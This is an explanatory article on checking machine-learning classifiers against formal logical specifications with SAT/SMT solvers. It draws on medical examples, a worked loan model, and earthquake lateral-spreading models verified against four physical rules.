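# Checking learned classifiers against readable logical specifications

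## What a classifier specification is and what accuracy leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may mark an e-mail as spam or legitimate, or a loan application as approved or refused. The input values it uses are called features, such as income and debt for a loan, or age and blood pressure for a patient. Many classifiers compute a number, called the score, and compare it with a threshold to pick the class.

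In machine learning, a training algorithm rather than a programmer produces the rule that turns features into a score, by fitting it to past examples labelled with the correct class. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from the aviation, railway and car industries, identifies this as a basic difference from ordinary software, because data rather than instructions determine how a learned component behaves. To find out how a learned classifier behaves, one therefore has to examine the classifier after training.

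People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. They can also check it against a specification (or property), a precise, machine-checkable statement of how the classifier must behave, for example "More income never turns an approved loan into a refused one." A banker can read this statement without knowing how the model works, and a program can often establish whether the model satisfies it for every possible applicant, including kinds of applicants absent from past records.

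### What accuracy measures

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, define accuracy as the probability that a classifier correctly labels a randomly drawn case. Nobody knows the exact distribution from which real cases come, so developers estimate this probability on a test set, a collection of examples that they kept out of training:

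accuracy = (test examples with the correct predicted class) / (all test examples)

A well-known weakness of accuracy is that it counts every error alike, so the more common class dominates it. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained three models on survey data to detect past misuse of prescription opioids. Only 11.7% of the respondents reported misuse, so a program that answered "no misuse" for everybody would be right about 88% of the time. The most accurate of the three models reached 86.7%, slightly less than that program, and missed 61.5% of the misuse cases. Other statistics on the same test set, such as the share of misuse cases that the model finds, reveal this kind of failure.

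Inputs missing from the test set are a harder problem, because no statistic computed on that set measures how the model behaves on them. Two models that agree on every test example have the same accuracy, however much they differ elsewhere. The part of the input domain where real examples occur is the model's data support. Outside it, the model still returns an answer, which depends largely on how the training algorithm extrapolates.

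### Asthma and pneumonia

A mid-1990s project shows that a good test result can hide problems in a model. Researchers wanted to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models available. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) Another program in the study learned human-readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

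The rule was true of the records. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule is dangerous as a guide to who can safely stay at home, because asthmatics without hospital care face a much higher risk.

A test set drawn from the same records cannot reveal the error, because the asthmatic patients in it received the same intensive care. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Interpretability* (2017) points out that a model with this pattern would do well on accuracy and related statistics and still be deadly in use. More records of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have supported the same rule.

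The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They still rejected the networks, because they could not find out what else the networks had learned, and chose logistic regression instead. That model had the same fault, but it was in one visible weight that they could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect every part. It again treated asthma as protective, and did the same with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications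 Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that the researchers believe the 1990s network had also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods, with AUC values from 0.843 to 0.858. A hospital that chose among the models by these figures would not learn how any of them handles asthma.

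The same dataset also has gaps. For 91% of the patients, the heart rate is 0, a code for "not measured or assumed normal", and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model's curve still covers this range, but not based on any example in it, so a prediction for a patient from another hospital with a measured pulse of 80 would have no data behind it. The predicted risk also drops after age 100. Caruana and colleagues doubt that the drop is real because very few patients in the data are 95 or older. For the same reason, an error there would barely change the test result.

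### A meningitis diagnosis without symptoms

Finding the asthma error took knowledge of how hospitals treat patients, but an error in a published decision tree for meningitis could be found from the model alone. A decision tree is a series of questions about the features, where each answer leads either to another question or to a final node that gives the class. *Non-Invasive Meningitis Diagnosis Using Decision Trees* (2020) presents a system that helps physicians diagnose meningitis from observable symptoms. The tree classifies suspected cases by whether the patient has meningococcal disease, a severe form that needs immediate treatment. It uses three patient traits (whether age is above 5, gender, and zone of residence) and six symptoms: stiff neck, vomiting, seizures, headache, coma, and petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin.

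*On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) examines a path through this tree that ends in the diagnosis and on which vomiting is the only symptom present. The other values on the path still force the diagnosis when the vomiting feature is left open to take either value. The paper then removes further features one at a time for as long as the diagnosis stays certain, which leaves four conditions: the patient is older than 5, is male, lives in zone 2 (an urban area) and has no headache. Every suspected case that meets these conditions receives the diagnosis, including a boy of six with none of the six symptoms. On another path, age and zone alone are enough to force the diagnosis.

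Béjar and colleagues suggest that an unbalanced dataset, a faulty training program or missing features could be the cause. They also note that the problem is hard to spot by reading the tree, even though people generally regard decision trees as the most readable models. The practical harm may be limited, because the tree is meant only for suspected cases, where a physician already has some reason for concern. Physicians may rarely use it on patients with none of the listed symptoms. Still, a tool that is supposed to diagnose from symptoms should not be able to ignore all of them.

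### Specification, counterexample and types of property

Both medical examples involve an expectation that a doctor could have written down in advance. According to Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, such a statement usually has two parts, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Let f be the classifier, D the domain of inputs to which the requirement applies, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. The specification then reads:

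for every x in D: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

For the meningitis tree, P(x) could be "x has none of the six symptoms" and Q could be "the class is not meningococcal disease". An input that satisfies P but not Q is a counterexample, and the six-year-old boy is one. This property is global, meaning it applies to every input in the stated domain, even where there are no data. It is also compound, because its condition names several features.

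The choice of the domain D is part of the specification and deserves as much care as the rest. If D includes impossible patients, checking can produce counterexamples that don't matter. Béjar and colleagues show how to exclude such inputs by adding a constraint to their formulas.

A local property applies only around one given input. The most common example is local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input x₀ do not change its class. With ε as the largest change allowed, it reads:

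for every x within distance ε of x₀: f(x) = f(x₀)

Developers usually repeat this check for each example in a test set and report the pass rate, the share of examples for which the property holds.

Some expectations cannot take the form of a condition on a single input. "Asthma never lowers the predicted risk" compares two patients who are alike in everything except asthma. This is a two-input property, for which the literature also uses the terms 2-safety property and hyperproperty. The main example is monotonicity: raising one feature, with all others fixed, never moves the score in the forbidden direction. For income and a loan score s, the formula is:

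for every x and x′ in D: if income(x) ≤ income(x′) and all other features are equal, then s(x) ≤ s(x′)

Audemard and colleagues give nearly the same expectation as an example of what a user may want to verify. If an applicant without a high income gets the loan, the bank should not deny it when only the income rises. The formula above is stricter because it constrains the score rather than the class, and a score can fall without crossing the threshold. Monotonicity is global here, but it would be local if x were one particular applicant and only x′ varied.

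### How a program checks a property

Nobody can test every input one by one when features such as income take a practically unlimited number of values. Verification tools therefore turn the problem around. A statement about every input is false exactly when at least one input violates it, so the tool negates the property and searches for a violation:

find x in D such that P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false

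The tool translates the model into logical constraints, adds the negated property and passes the combined formula to a solver. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. SAT solvers work with variables that are true or false, while SMT solvers can also handle arithmetic, such as "income is at least 50". For a two-input property, the constraints contain the model twice, once for x and once for x′.

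The check has three possible verdicts. If the solver finds a solution, the property fails, and the solution is a concrete counterexample that people can inspect. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds for the entire domain. The verdict may also be unknown, either because the tool reaches its time limit or because it saves time by checking a simplified model and cannot determine whether a violation also occurs in the original. Dolcetti and colleagues explain that methods that simplify the model can handle larger models and miss no real violations, but can raise false alarms.

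How often a check ends without an answer depends on the model. Audemard and colleagues proved that nine types of question, including whether a feature is monotone, have efficient algorithms for single decision trees. They also proved that if P differs from NP, as is widely conjectured, none of these questions has an efficient algorithm for random forests or boosted trees. These tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are among the models practitioners use most. The results concern the worst case, however, and Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that hard problems of this kind are often solvable in practice and that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. Dolcetti and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that even simple analyses of learned models can take anywhere from seconds to days.

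### A worked example: income and debt

A small loan model is enough to follow the whole procedure by hand. It has two features, income and debt, both in thousands. Its score is the sum of three parts:

- +2 if income is at least 50, otherwise +1
- −0.5 if debt is at least 20, otherwise +1
- −2 if income is at least 50 and debt is at least 20, otherwise 0

A score above 0 means approval. Each part is a very small decision tree, so the model is a tree ensemble, although a real one may contain hundreds of trees and needs a systematic encoding before a solver can handle it. Only four different scores are possible:

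| | Income below 50 | Income 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Debt below 20 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, approved | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, approved |
| Debt 20 or more | 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, approved | 2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, refused |

The property is "more income never hurts". Its negation is that there are two applicants with the same debt where the one with the higher income has the lower score. The scores are equal if both incomes are on the same side of 50, so a violation requires one income below 50 and the other at least 50. Raising income across 50 adds 1 through the first part of the score. If debt is 20 or more, it also subtracts 2 through the third part, for a net change of −1.

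At a debt of 25, an applicant with an income of 49 scores 0.5 and gets the loan, while one with an income of 51 scores −0.5 and does not. This pair is a counterexample, so the property fails. At a debt of 10, the same two incomes score 2 and 3. If the specification covers only applicants with debt below 20, the property holds.

The opposite property for debt, "more debt never helps", holds everywhere. Raising debt past 20 lowers the score by 1.5 for low incomes and by 3.5 for high ones.

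The problem with income comes from a feature interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the score depends on the value of another. Without the third part, crossing 50 would add 1 to the score at any level of debt, and anyone could confirm this from the income part alone. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs describe the same advantage in linear models, where the sign of a single coefficient determines the direction of a feature's effect for all inputs, but a random forest has no such coefficient.

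Some interactions are sensible. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, predicted risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult cancers. A solver cannot tell a sensible interaction from a harmful one, so people have to decide which interactions to allow when they write the specification.

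### The same fault under other measures

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 applicants, of whom 8 have both a high income and a high debt, and all 8 would have repaid the loan. The model wrongly refuses all 8, which lowers its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A developer who sees 94.2% instead of 95% has little reason to look for a systematic fault, even though the model refuses every applicant of this type.

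If the test set contains no such applicants, a second model that lacks the third part of the score would have exactly the same accuracy as the first. It would approve a loan for an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 25, with a score of 1.5, where the first model refuses it. Only the second model satisfies "more income never hurts", but accuracy on this test set would not distinguish them.

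Averages can also hide the fault. A common way to study a feature is to change it for all applicants and plot the average score. If a tenth of the applicants have a debt of 20 or more, raising income past 50 subtracts 1 from their scores and adds 1 to everyone else's. The average effect is +0.8, so the plot shows the score rising with income.

A local robustness check may also miss this fault. One such check moves income by up to 2 in either direction and requires the class to stay the same. For the applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 25, it covers incomes from 68 to 72. The score is −0.5 over that whole range, so the check passes, even though this applicant is in the middle of the faulty region and would get the loan with an income of 40. The check fails only for applicants with a debt of at least 20 and an income within 2 of the line at 50. If the test set has no such applicants,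 the local pass rate is 100%.

A wider check would find the fault, since lowering the income of 70 by 25 crosses the line. But to choose that width, a developer would already have to suspect where the fault was. Wide checks also have a drawback, because every useful classifier changes its class somewhere, and local robustness fails near each such change, legitimate or not. If the check moved debt by 2 instead of income, it would fail for an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 19, because the model approves this loan but refuses it at a debt of 21. Most lenders want higher debt to lead to refusal. Monotonicity fails only for changes in the wrong direction, and its global form does not depend on which applicants are in the test set.

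However, neither a verdict of "fails" nor a single counterexample shows how large a violation is or how many inputs it affects. The loan model would get the same verdict if the fault affected only debts between 25 and 25.1.

### What specifications leave out

Accuracy measures how well a classifier's predictions agree with real outcomes, which no specification of this kind captures. A model that approves every application satisfies "more income never hurts", "more debt never helps" and every local robustness property, but it is worthless for lending. Likewise, a tree that never diagnoses meningococcal disease satisfies the rule that the disease must not be diagnosed in a patient without symptoms. Specifications rule out certain kinds of behaviour, but finding out which of the remaining models predicts well requires data.

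Data also contain detail that experts would not think to write down. For the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided each continuous feature into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. With the original values, the model showed details such as a small jump in risk at age 67, which they tentatively connect with retirement and its effects on activity and health insurance. Probably no one would have put this jump into a specification beforehand.

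Finally, a specification can be wrong. Perhaps people with high incomes and high debts default more often than people with lower incomes and the same debts, and the third part of the loan score reflects this. A lender who enforces "more income never hurts" would then lose accuracy on real cases, which would be a reason to recheck both the rule and the records. In the pneumonia project, the records were misleading, and the researchers could explain why because they knew how hospitals had treated asthmatic patients, but a lender may have no comparable explanation.

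## Earthquake ground-failure models checked against four physical rules

During a strong earthquake, loose, waterlogged soil can lose its strength and flow like a liquid. Near a riverbank, such ground may slide sideways towards the river. Engineers call this lateral spreading, and it damages buried pipes, bridge foundations and building footings. After the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, researchers compiled a dataset of 7,291 sites and used remote-sensing images to measure how far the ground had moved. A site counts as spreading if it moved more than 0.3 metres, as 3,055 (42%) did.

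Engineers expect stronger shaking to make lateral spreading more likely. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) trained a model with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree reduces the errors of the earlier ones. The model labelled 84.2% of the test sites correctly, but at many sites very strong shaking lowered the predicted risk. Kumar later wrote four such expectations as formal rules in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), and used a solver to check trained models against them.

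Kumar's models use four features:

- groundwater depth, from 0.37 to 6.05 metres
- distance to the nearest free face, an open bank towards which the ground can move, from 0 to 3.29 kilometres
- slope of the ground, from 0 to 10.92%
- shaking, measured as peak ground acceleration, from 0.33 to 0.57 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity

A model computes a score s from these inputs. It predicts spreading when s is above 0, which corresponds to a probability above 50%.

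### The four rules

The rules apply to a domain X, which rounds the ranges above and contains all but two of the sites.

- Rule A, deep groundwater: if the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model must not predict spreading. For every x in X: if depth(x) > 5, then s(x) ≤ 0.
- Rule B, monotonicity in shaking: stronger shaking never lowers the score. For every x and x′ in X: if shaking(x) ≤ shaking(x′) and the other three features are equal, then s(x) ≤ s(x′).
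- Rule C, far away with weak shaking: for every x in X: if distance(x) > 2.5 and shaking(x) < 0.35, then s(x) ≤ 0.
- Rule D, the same on flat ground: for every x in X: if slope(x) < 0.1 and distance(x) > 2.5 and shaking(x) < 0.35, then s(x) ≤ 0.

Rule B is a two-input property, and C and D are compound properties. Any input that meets the condition of D also meets the condition of C, and both rules then require the same thing, so a model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar includes D as a diagnostic, to check whether a model that breaks C also breaks it on flat ground, where there is even less reason for the soil to move.

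Only rule B follows from general soil physics. The numbers in the other rules are engineering judgements for Christchurch, and Kumar advises users elsewhere to set their own. For rule A, earlier research found that liquefaction has negligible effects at the surface once the groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres, and Kumar chose 5 metres to leave a safety margin.

### How the solver checks a sum of trees

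Kumar first rewrites the trained model as a formula. Each question in a tree becomes an if-then-else term, with the terms for later questions nested inside it, and each final node becomes a number. The score is the sum of all the trees plus a starting constant. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees and a starting constant of 0:

- tree 1: if depth < 2.5, then (if shaking < 0.42, then 0.3, else 0.5), else (if shaking < 0.42, then −0.1, else 0.05)
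- tree 2: if distance < 1, then 0.2, else −0.3

To check rule A, the solver searches for an input with a depth above 5 and a score above 0. A depth above 5 rules out the first half of tree 1, so tree 1 contributes −0.1 or 0.05, and tree 2 contributes 0.2 or −0.3. Two of the four possible sums are positive, −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The solver returns an input that produces one of them, which shows that this small model breaks rule A. One such input is a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 kilometres and shaking of 0.45 g, which gives 0.25.

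Kumar's main XGBoost model has 100 trees, each at most five splits deep, with 2,380 leaves in total. Kumar checked it with the SMT solver Z3. XGBoost rounds numbers to 32 bits while Z3 calculates exactly, so Kumar rounded the thresholds and inputs in the formula the same way. Kumar also ran every counterexample through the original model to confirm that its output breaks the rule.

In principle, this search always ends. Every question compares one feature with a fixed number, so the trees cut the domain into finitely many boxes, each with a constant score. For formulas of this kind, solvers have a complete method, which finds a solution or proves that none exists. The verdict "unknown" can therefore only result from a time or memory limit. That limit can matter, because the 2,280 questions in the 100 trees could produce roughly 100 billion boxes. The solver discards whole groups of boxes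 at once instead of checking each one, as it does with half of tree 1 in the example.

Rule B is harder to check because the formula has to contain the model twice. Checking an XGBoost model that satisfies the rule took 480 seconds. Kumar also found a shortcut. If no single tree lowers its output when shaking increases, the sum of the trees cannot fall either. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. The shortcut can prove that the rule holds but not that it fails, because if one tree lowers its output, another may offset the decrease.

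Kumar also checked explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a curve for each feature and a two-dimensional map for some pairs of features, as does the later pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. The curves and maps consist of flat steps, so they also translate into if-then-else terms, about 2,900 for the curves and 23,400 for six maps. Although people can read the EBM much more easily than XGBoost, Z3 needed 1,331 seconds to find a violation of rule C in the unconstrained EBM and only 0.19 seconds in XGBoost.

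### Which models satisfy the rules

Kumar trained the models on 5,832 sites and tested them on the other 1,459. Some of them had monotone constraints, a training setting that forces the score to move in only one direction as a given feature increases. Five models went through the check of all four rules:

| Model | Test accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
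| XGBoost, constrained in depth, distance and shaking | 69.3% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| EBM, constrained in shaking | 70.5% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM, constrained in all four features | 67.2% | fails | holds | holds | holds |

For comparison, a program that always answered "no spreading" would be right at about 58% of the sites and would satisfy all four rules.

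Kumar describes the work as a verify-fix-verify loop, in which an engineer trains a model for accuracy, checks it, uses the counterexamples to choose a correction, then retrains and checks again. Without the second check, an engineer might assume that the constraints had solved the problem. With the constraints, XGBoost satisfied rule B, but the solver still found a site 11 metres from the free face, with groundwater 5.014 metres deep, where the model predicts spreading. Even the last model in the table breaks rule A, so the loop did not produce a model that satisfies all the rules.

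The solver found a violation of rule C in the unconstrained XGBoost model that ordinary testing missed. The model gives a 54% probability of spreading at a site 2.501 kilometres from a free face, on nearly flat ground with the weakest shaking. Kumar also searched for violations with evenly spaced test points and found none, even with 1.6 billion points, which took 184 seconds. The violation occupies a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from a free face, which is narrower than the spacing of about 16 metres between neighbouring test points.

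But this also means the violation is tiny. If the strip is the whole violation, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 2.51 kilometres would have changed the verdict to "holds", and no engineer would claim to know the safe distance that precisely. The failure of rule A is much more robust, since the model broke it at every threshold Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres.

A single counterexample may also understate how badly a model breaks a rule, because the solver returns any violation it finds, not necessarily the worst. One counterexample to rule A has a score of 0.065, or a probability of 52%, which looks borderline. For another site with groundwater 5.65 metres deep, the same model predicts spreading with a probability of 91%. Kumar says that the fully constrained EBM breaks rule A by a thin margin, based on a counterexample with a probability of 50.3%, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. But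 in this model, a steeper slope or stronger shaking never lowers the score, so the violation at a slope of 10.5% and shaking of 0.57 g must be at least as large and could be much larger.

Kumar also compared 33 variants with different tree depths, numbers of trees and numbers of pair maps. The 16 unconstrained variants reached accuracies between 74.0% and 84.2%, and the 17 constrained ones between 67.2% and 70.5%. A figure plots accuracy against "compliance", which refers only to rule B. Kumar measured compliance by increasing the shaking for each of 120 combinations of the other features. The unconstrained XGBoost models failed for all 120 combinations, and the unconstrained EBMs for 116.

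According to the paper's abstract, no variant is more than 80% accurate while fully complying with the specification set. This is still correct, because a model that breaks rule B cannot satisfy all four rules. However, the comparison doesn't show how accuracy relates to rules A, C and D. The only evidence on that comes from the five models in the table, none of which satisfies all four rules.

### Rules about combinations of features

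The model with two small trees also helps to explain why monotone constraints, which fix the direction of an effect but not its size, are not enough. In this model, stronger shaking never lowers the score, and deeper groundwater or a greater distance from a free face never raises it. These directions are all correct, but the model still breaks rule A because a nearby free face outweighs deep groundwater, even when the shaking is weak.

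The same can happen with a compound rule. Beyond 2.5 kilometres, tree 2 contributes −0.3. With shaking below 0.35 g, tree 1 contributes at most 0.3, so the highest possible score is exactly 0 and rule C just holds. If the 0.3 in tree 1 were 0.35, all the directions would still be correct, but the model would break rule C because a distant site with weak shaking and shallow groundwater would score 0.05.

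A violation of a compound rule does not prove that the model contains a feature interaction. In an additive model without pair maps, the score is a constant plus four separate curves. Rule C holds exactly when the following sum is at most 0:

constant + highest value of the depth curve + highest value of the slope curve + highest value of the distance curve beyond 2.5 km + highest value of the shaking curve below 0.35 g

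Anyone can read these values from the curves. If the sum is positive, the rule fails even without any interaction. Finding an interaction requires comparing a feature's effect in different situations. In tree 1, raising the shaking past 0.42 g adds 0.2 when the groundwater is shallow but only 0.15 when it is deep, so the interaction is 0.05.

When features interact, the highest values of the separate curves are no longer enough to determine the worst case. It may lie at an unexpected combination of feature values, so the solver has to search for it. Compound rules are useful here because they limit the total score, including any contribution from interactions, so the person writing the rule does not need to know which interactions the model has learned.

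Some interactions can be seen without a solver. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an EBM on the same 7,291 sites, with elevation as a fifth feature, and inspected its maps. The map for groundwater and shaking subtracts 0.7 from the score when groundwater is shallower than 1.2 metres and shaking exceeds 0.51 g, although this combination is among the most dangerous. Inspection works here because each map has only two dimensions, whereas a path through one of Kumar's XGBoost trees can involve all four features, and the model adds up 100 such trees.

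### SHAP and the deep-groundwater violation

Engineers often examine such models with SHAP, which gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the score for a single prediction. These numbers add up to the difference between that score and a baseline.

Kumar applied SHAP to the site with groundwater 5.65 metres deep and a 91% predicted probability of spreading. The SHAP values were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater depth. This prediction breaks rule A because of the groundwater depth, but SHAP ranks that feature last. An engineer who looked only at the large contributions might see strong shaking and a steep slope and find the prediction reasonable.

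SHAP correctly showed that groundwater depth had little influence on this prediction, which is the model's flaw. An engineer who had rule A in mind could see the problem without a solver, from the small negative SHAP value or just from the depth and the predicted class. Plotting SHAP values for many sites can also reveal a fault. Hsiao and colleagues found the problem with shaking this way in 2024, and in Kumar's own plot the contribution of shaking drops sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g. But a plot of existing sites cannot prove that a model has no violations elsewhere.

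SHAP's usual charts also do not separate the effects of interactions. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) illustrates the problem with the function x + y + xy, where it is unclear how to divide the product between x and y. The paper's tool plots how the prediction changes with one feature, first for all the data and then for examples that resemble the case in question in more and more features. Each curve uses at least 50 examples, all of them real. This would not help much with rule C, because only four training sites meet the rule's condition, so most of the curve would come from sites that do not.

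### Proving explanations for additive models

A solver can also explain a prediction by finding a set of features whose values alone guarantee the predicted class, like the four conditions that Béjar and colleagues found in the meningitis tree. Ideally, the set is as small as possible.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest such set for additive models made of neural networks. In the simplest of these models, each network receives one feature, so there are no interactions, and the number of solver checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. If each network may receive several features, finding the smallest set can require exponentially many checks, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. The researchers also proved that each check can itself be hard, even when the number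 of features per network stays below some fixed limit.

They also found two ways around the problem. One is to use models in which the groups of interacting features overlap only a little. The other is to accept a stricter kind of explanation, for which each part of the model can be checked separately. Their example has three features that are either 0 or 1, and the score is the sum of two parts that share the second feature. The first and third features are fixed at 1:

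| Second feature | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive in both cases, so the first and third features are enough to force the class. A separate check adds the worst value of each part, −2 and −2, to get −4. That score is impossible because the second feature would have to be both 0 and 1. A separate check can therefore reject a valid explanation, but it never accepts an invalid one. Kumar's shortcut for rule B has the same limitation.

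These results have little practical effect on the Christchurch models, because four features have only 16 possible subsets and a program can try them all. The proof also concerns neural networks and explanations of single predictions, not tree-based EBMs or rules for the whole domain. It matters for models with many features, where proving how the parts behave together can be hard even when each part is readable.

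### Whether real sites break the rules

The data barely test rules C and D. Only four training sites meet the condition of C and only one meets that of D, and none of them spread. Kumar also chose the thresholds with the Christchurch observations in mind. The 2.5 kilometre threshold is beyond the farthest documented spreading, and the 0.35 g threshold is below the weakest shaking at which anyone confirmed it. The lack of contrary sites is therefore partly a result of how Kumar chose the thresholds.

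One site in the 2024 study by Hsiao and colleagues comes fairly close to breaking rule C. The ground there moved 0.388 metres, although the site was 2.1 kilometres from the Avon River and the shaking reached only 0.367 g. However, the researchers ignored a small stream nearby, so an open bank was probably much closer. A site with the same kind of error and a measured distance of 2.6 kilometres could appear to break the rule without contradicting the physics behind it.

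Deep groundwater is also rare. In the 2024 study of 6,505 sites from the same earthquake, the researchers flagged 117 sites with groundwater deeper than 3.7 metres as outliers. Even fewer can exceed the 5-metre depth in rule A.

The data clearly contradict Rule B, however. In the 2024 training data, 83% of the sites with shaking above 0.52 g did not spread, while 46% of those with shaking of only 0.37 to 0.375 g did. The 2026 study reports a similar pattern at sites with shallow groundwater. Of the 35 training sites with groundwater shallower than 1.2 metres and shaking above 0.51 g, only two spread.

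The rule compares sites that are equal in every other feature, so no pair of these sites strictly disproves it. Even sites that match on the features the model uses, such as depth, distance and slope, can have different soils. In 2026, Hsiao and colleagues suggested that soil type was the missing cause, a reasonable guess since clay, for example, does not liquefy easily. However, their earlier results do not support the idea that soil data would solve the problem. When they added four soil measurements to an XGBoost model in 2024, shaking remained the most important feature, its effect was still in the wrong direction, and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.8%. Those four measurements may describe the soil too roughly, though.

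Location may explain more of it. Many of the sites with strong shaking but no spreading were on higher ground, farther from the river. In a single earthquake, shaking strength depends heavily on location, so a model can use it as a proxy for location within the city. Some labels are also in doubt. In one area with shaking between 0.43 and 0.47 g, the images indicated spreading at most of the higher sites, but a database of ground observations recorded only minor liquefaction and no sideways movement.

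This resembles the asthma problem in the pneumonia data. The pattern helps predict ground failure in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, but it would be unreliable for another earthquake with a different distribution of shaking.

### Where the lost accuracy comes from

Kumar reports that physical consistency measurably reduces accuracy. For XGBoost, constraints on three features lowered accuracy by 13.2 percentage points, or about 190 of the 1,459 test sites. This casts doubt on Kumar's explanation that the unphysical pattern found in 2024 did little harm to accuracy because it was confined to regions with few data. If that were the full explanation, removing the pattern would not affect so many test sites.

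Rules C and D cannot account for much of the lost accuracy. A developer could keep the model and change its answer to "no spreading" wherever the condition of rule C applies. This would change at most four predictions in the training data, all correctly. Few sites have deep groundwater, so the same correction for rule A would also affect few sites. Kumar mentions such corrections as a possible extension. Applied to the EBM with a constraint on shaking alone, they would make it satisfy all four rules, probably with an accuracy of about 70%. They would not break rule B, because they never lower the score at strong shaking without also limiting it at weaker shaking. The resulting model would be crude, since its answer could change abruptly at a depth of 5 metres, but it would be more accurate than the fully constrained EBM and satisfy one more rule.

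Most of the loss therefore seems to come from rule B or the way Kumar enforced it. The EBM lost 9.6 points with a constraint on shaking alone, and only another 3.3 with constraints on the other three features.

Monotone constraints do not always reduce performance this much. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared models with and without them on five credit-default and bankruptcy datasets. The constraints reduced AUC by roughly 0 to 2.9%, with the largest losses on smaller datasets with many constrained features. Lenders' expectations probably fit their data better than rule B fits the Christchurch data.

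The training method may also contribute. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, found that LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost, restricted its trees more than monotonicity requires. But their improved methods reduced prediction error on a census dataset by only about 1% early in training and 0.1% at the best point, so a better algorithm of this kind is unlikely to recover 13 points.

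For EBMs, the developers recommend correcting the curves after training, even though the release notes for *Version 0.6.0* (paulbkoch, 2024) introduce constraints during training. A reply in *Monotone models*, a discussion on the software's website, explains that models constrained during training tend to compensate through correlated features. A model could then satisfy rule B while part of the same misleading pattern moves to slope or distance.

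In 2026, Hsiao and colleagues corrected their EBM after training. They replaced its curves for groundwater, shaking and distance with curves that run in the expected direction, and changed the parts of three maps that differed most from physical expectations. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%, a much smaller loss than in Kumar's models. Kumar puts Hsiao's loss at about 10 points, citing an unpublished manuscript of the same work. AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, or about 9%, three times the largest loss Koklev found.

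This method has a smaller loss but enforces less. The researchers left the map for elevation and shaking unchanged, although it had the most influence in the original model. Stronger shaking could still lower the score through that map, and nobody checked the corrected model with a solver. The model had elevation as an additional feature, so the two losses are not directly comparable.

Accuracy and the rule conflict at one of their sites, which was 90 metres from the river and experienced shaking of 0.52 g. The ground there did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its map for distance and shaking subtracted 3.7 from the score. In the corrected model, the map adds 3.2, and the prediction is wrong. The researchers prefer the corrected model because the way it reaches its predictions is consistent with physics. That is a good argument for using it in a future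 earthquake, but data from Christchurch alone cannot confirm that argument.

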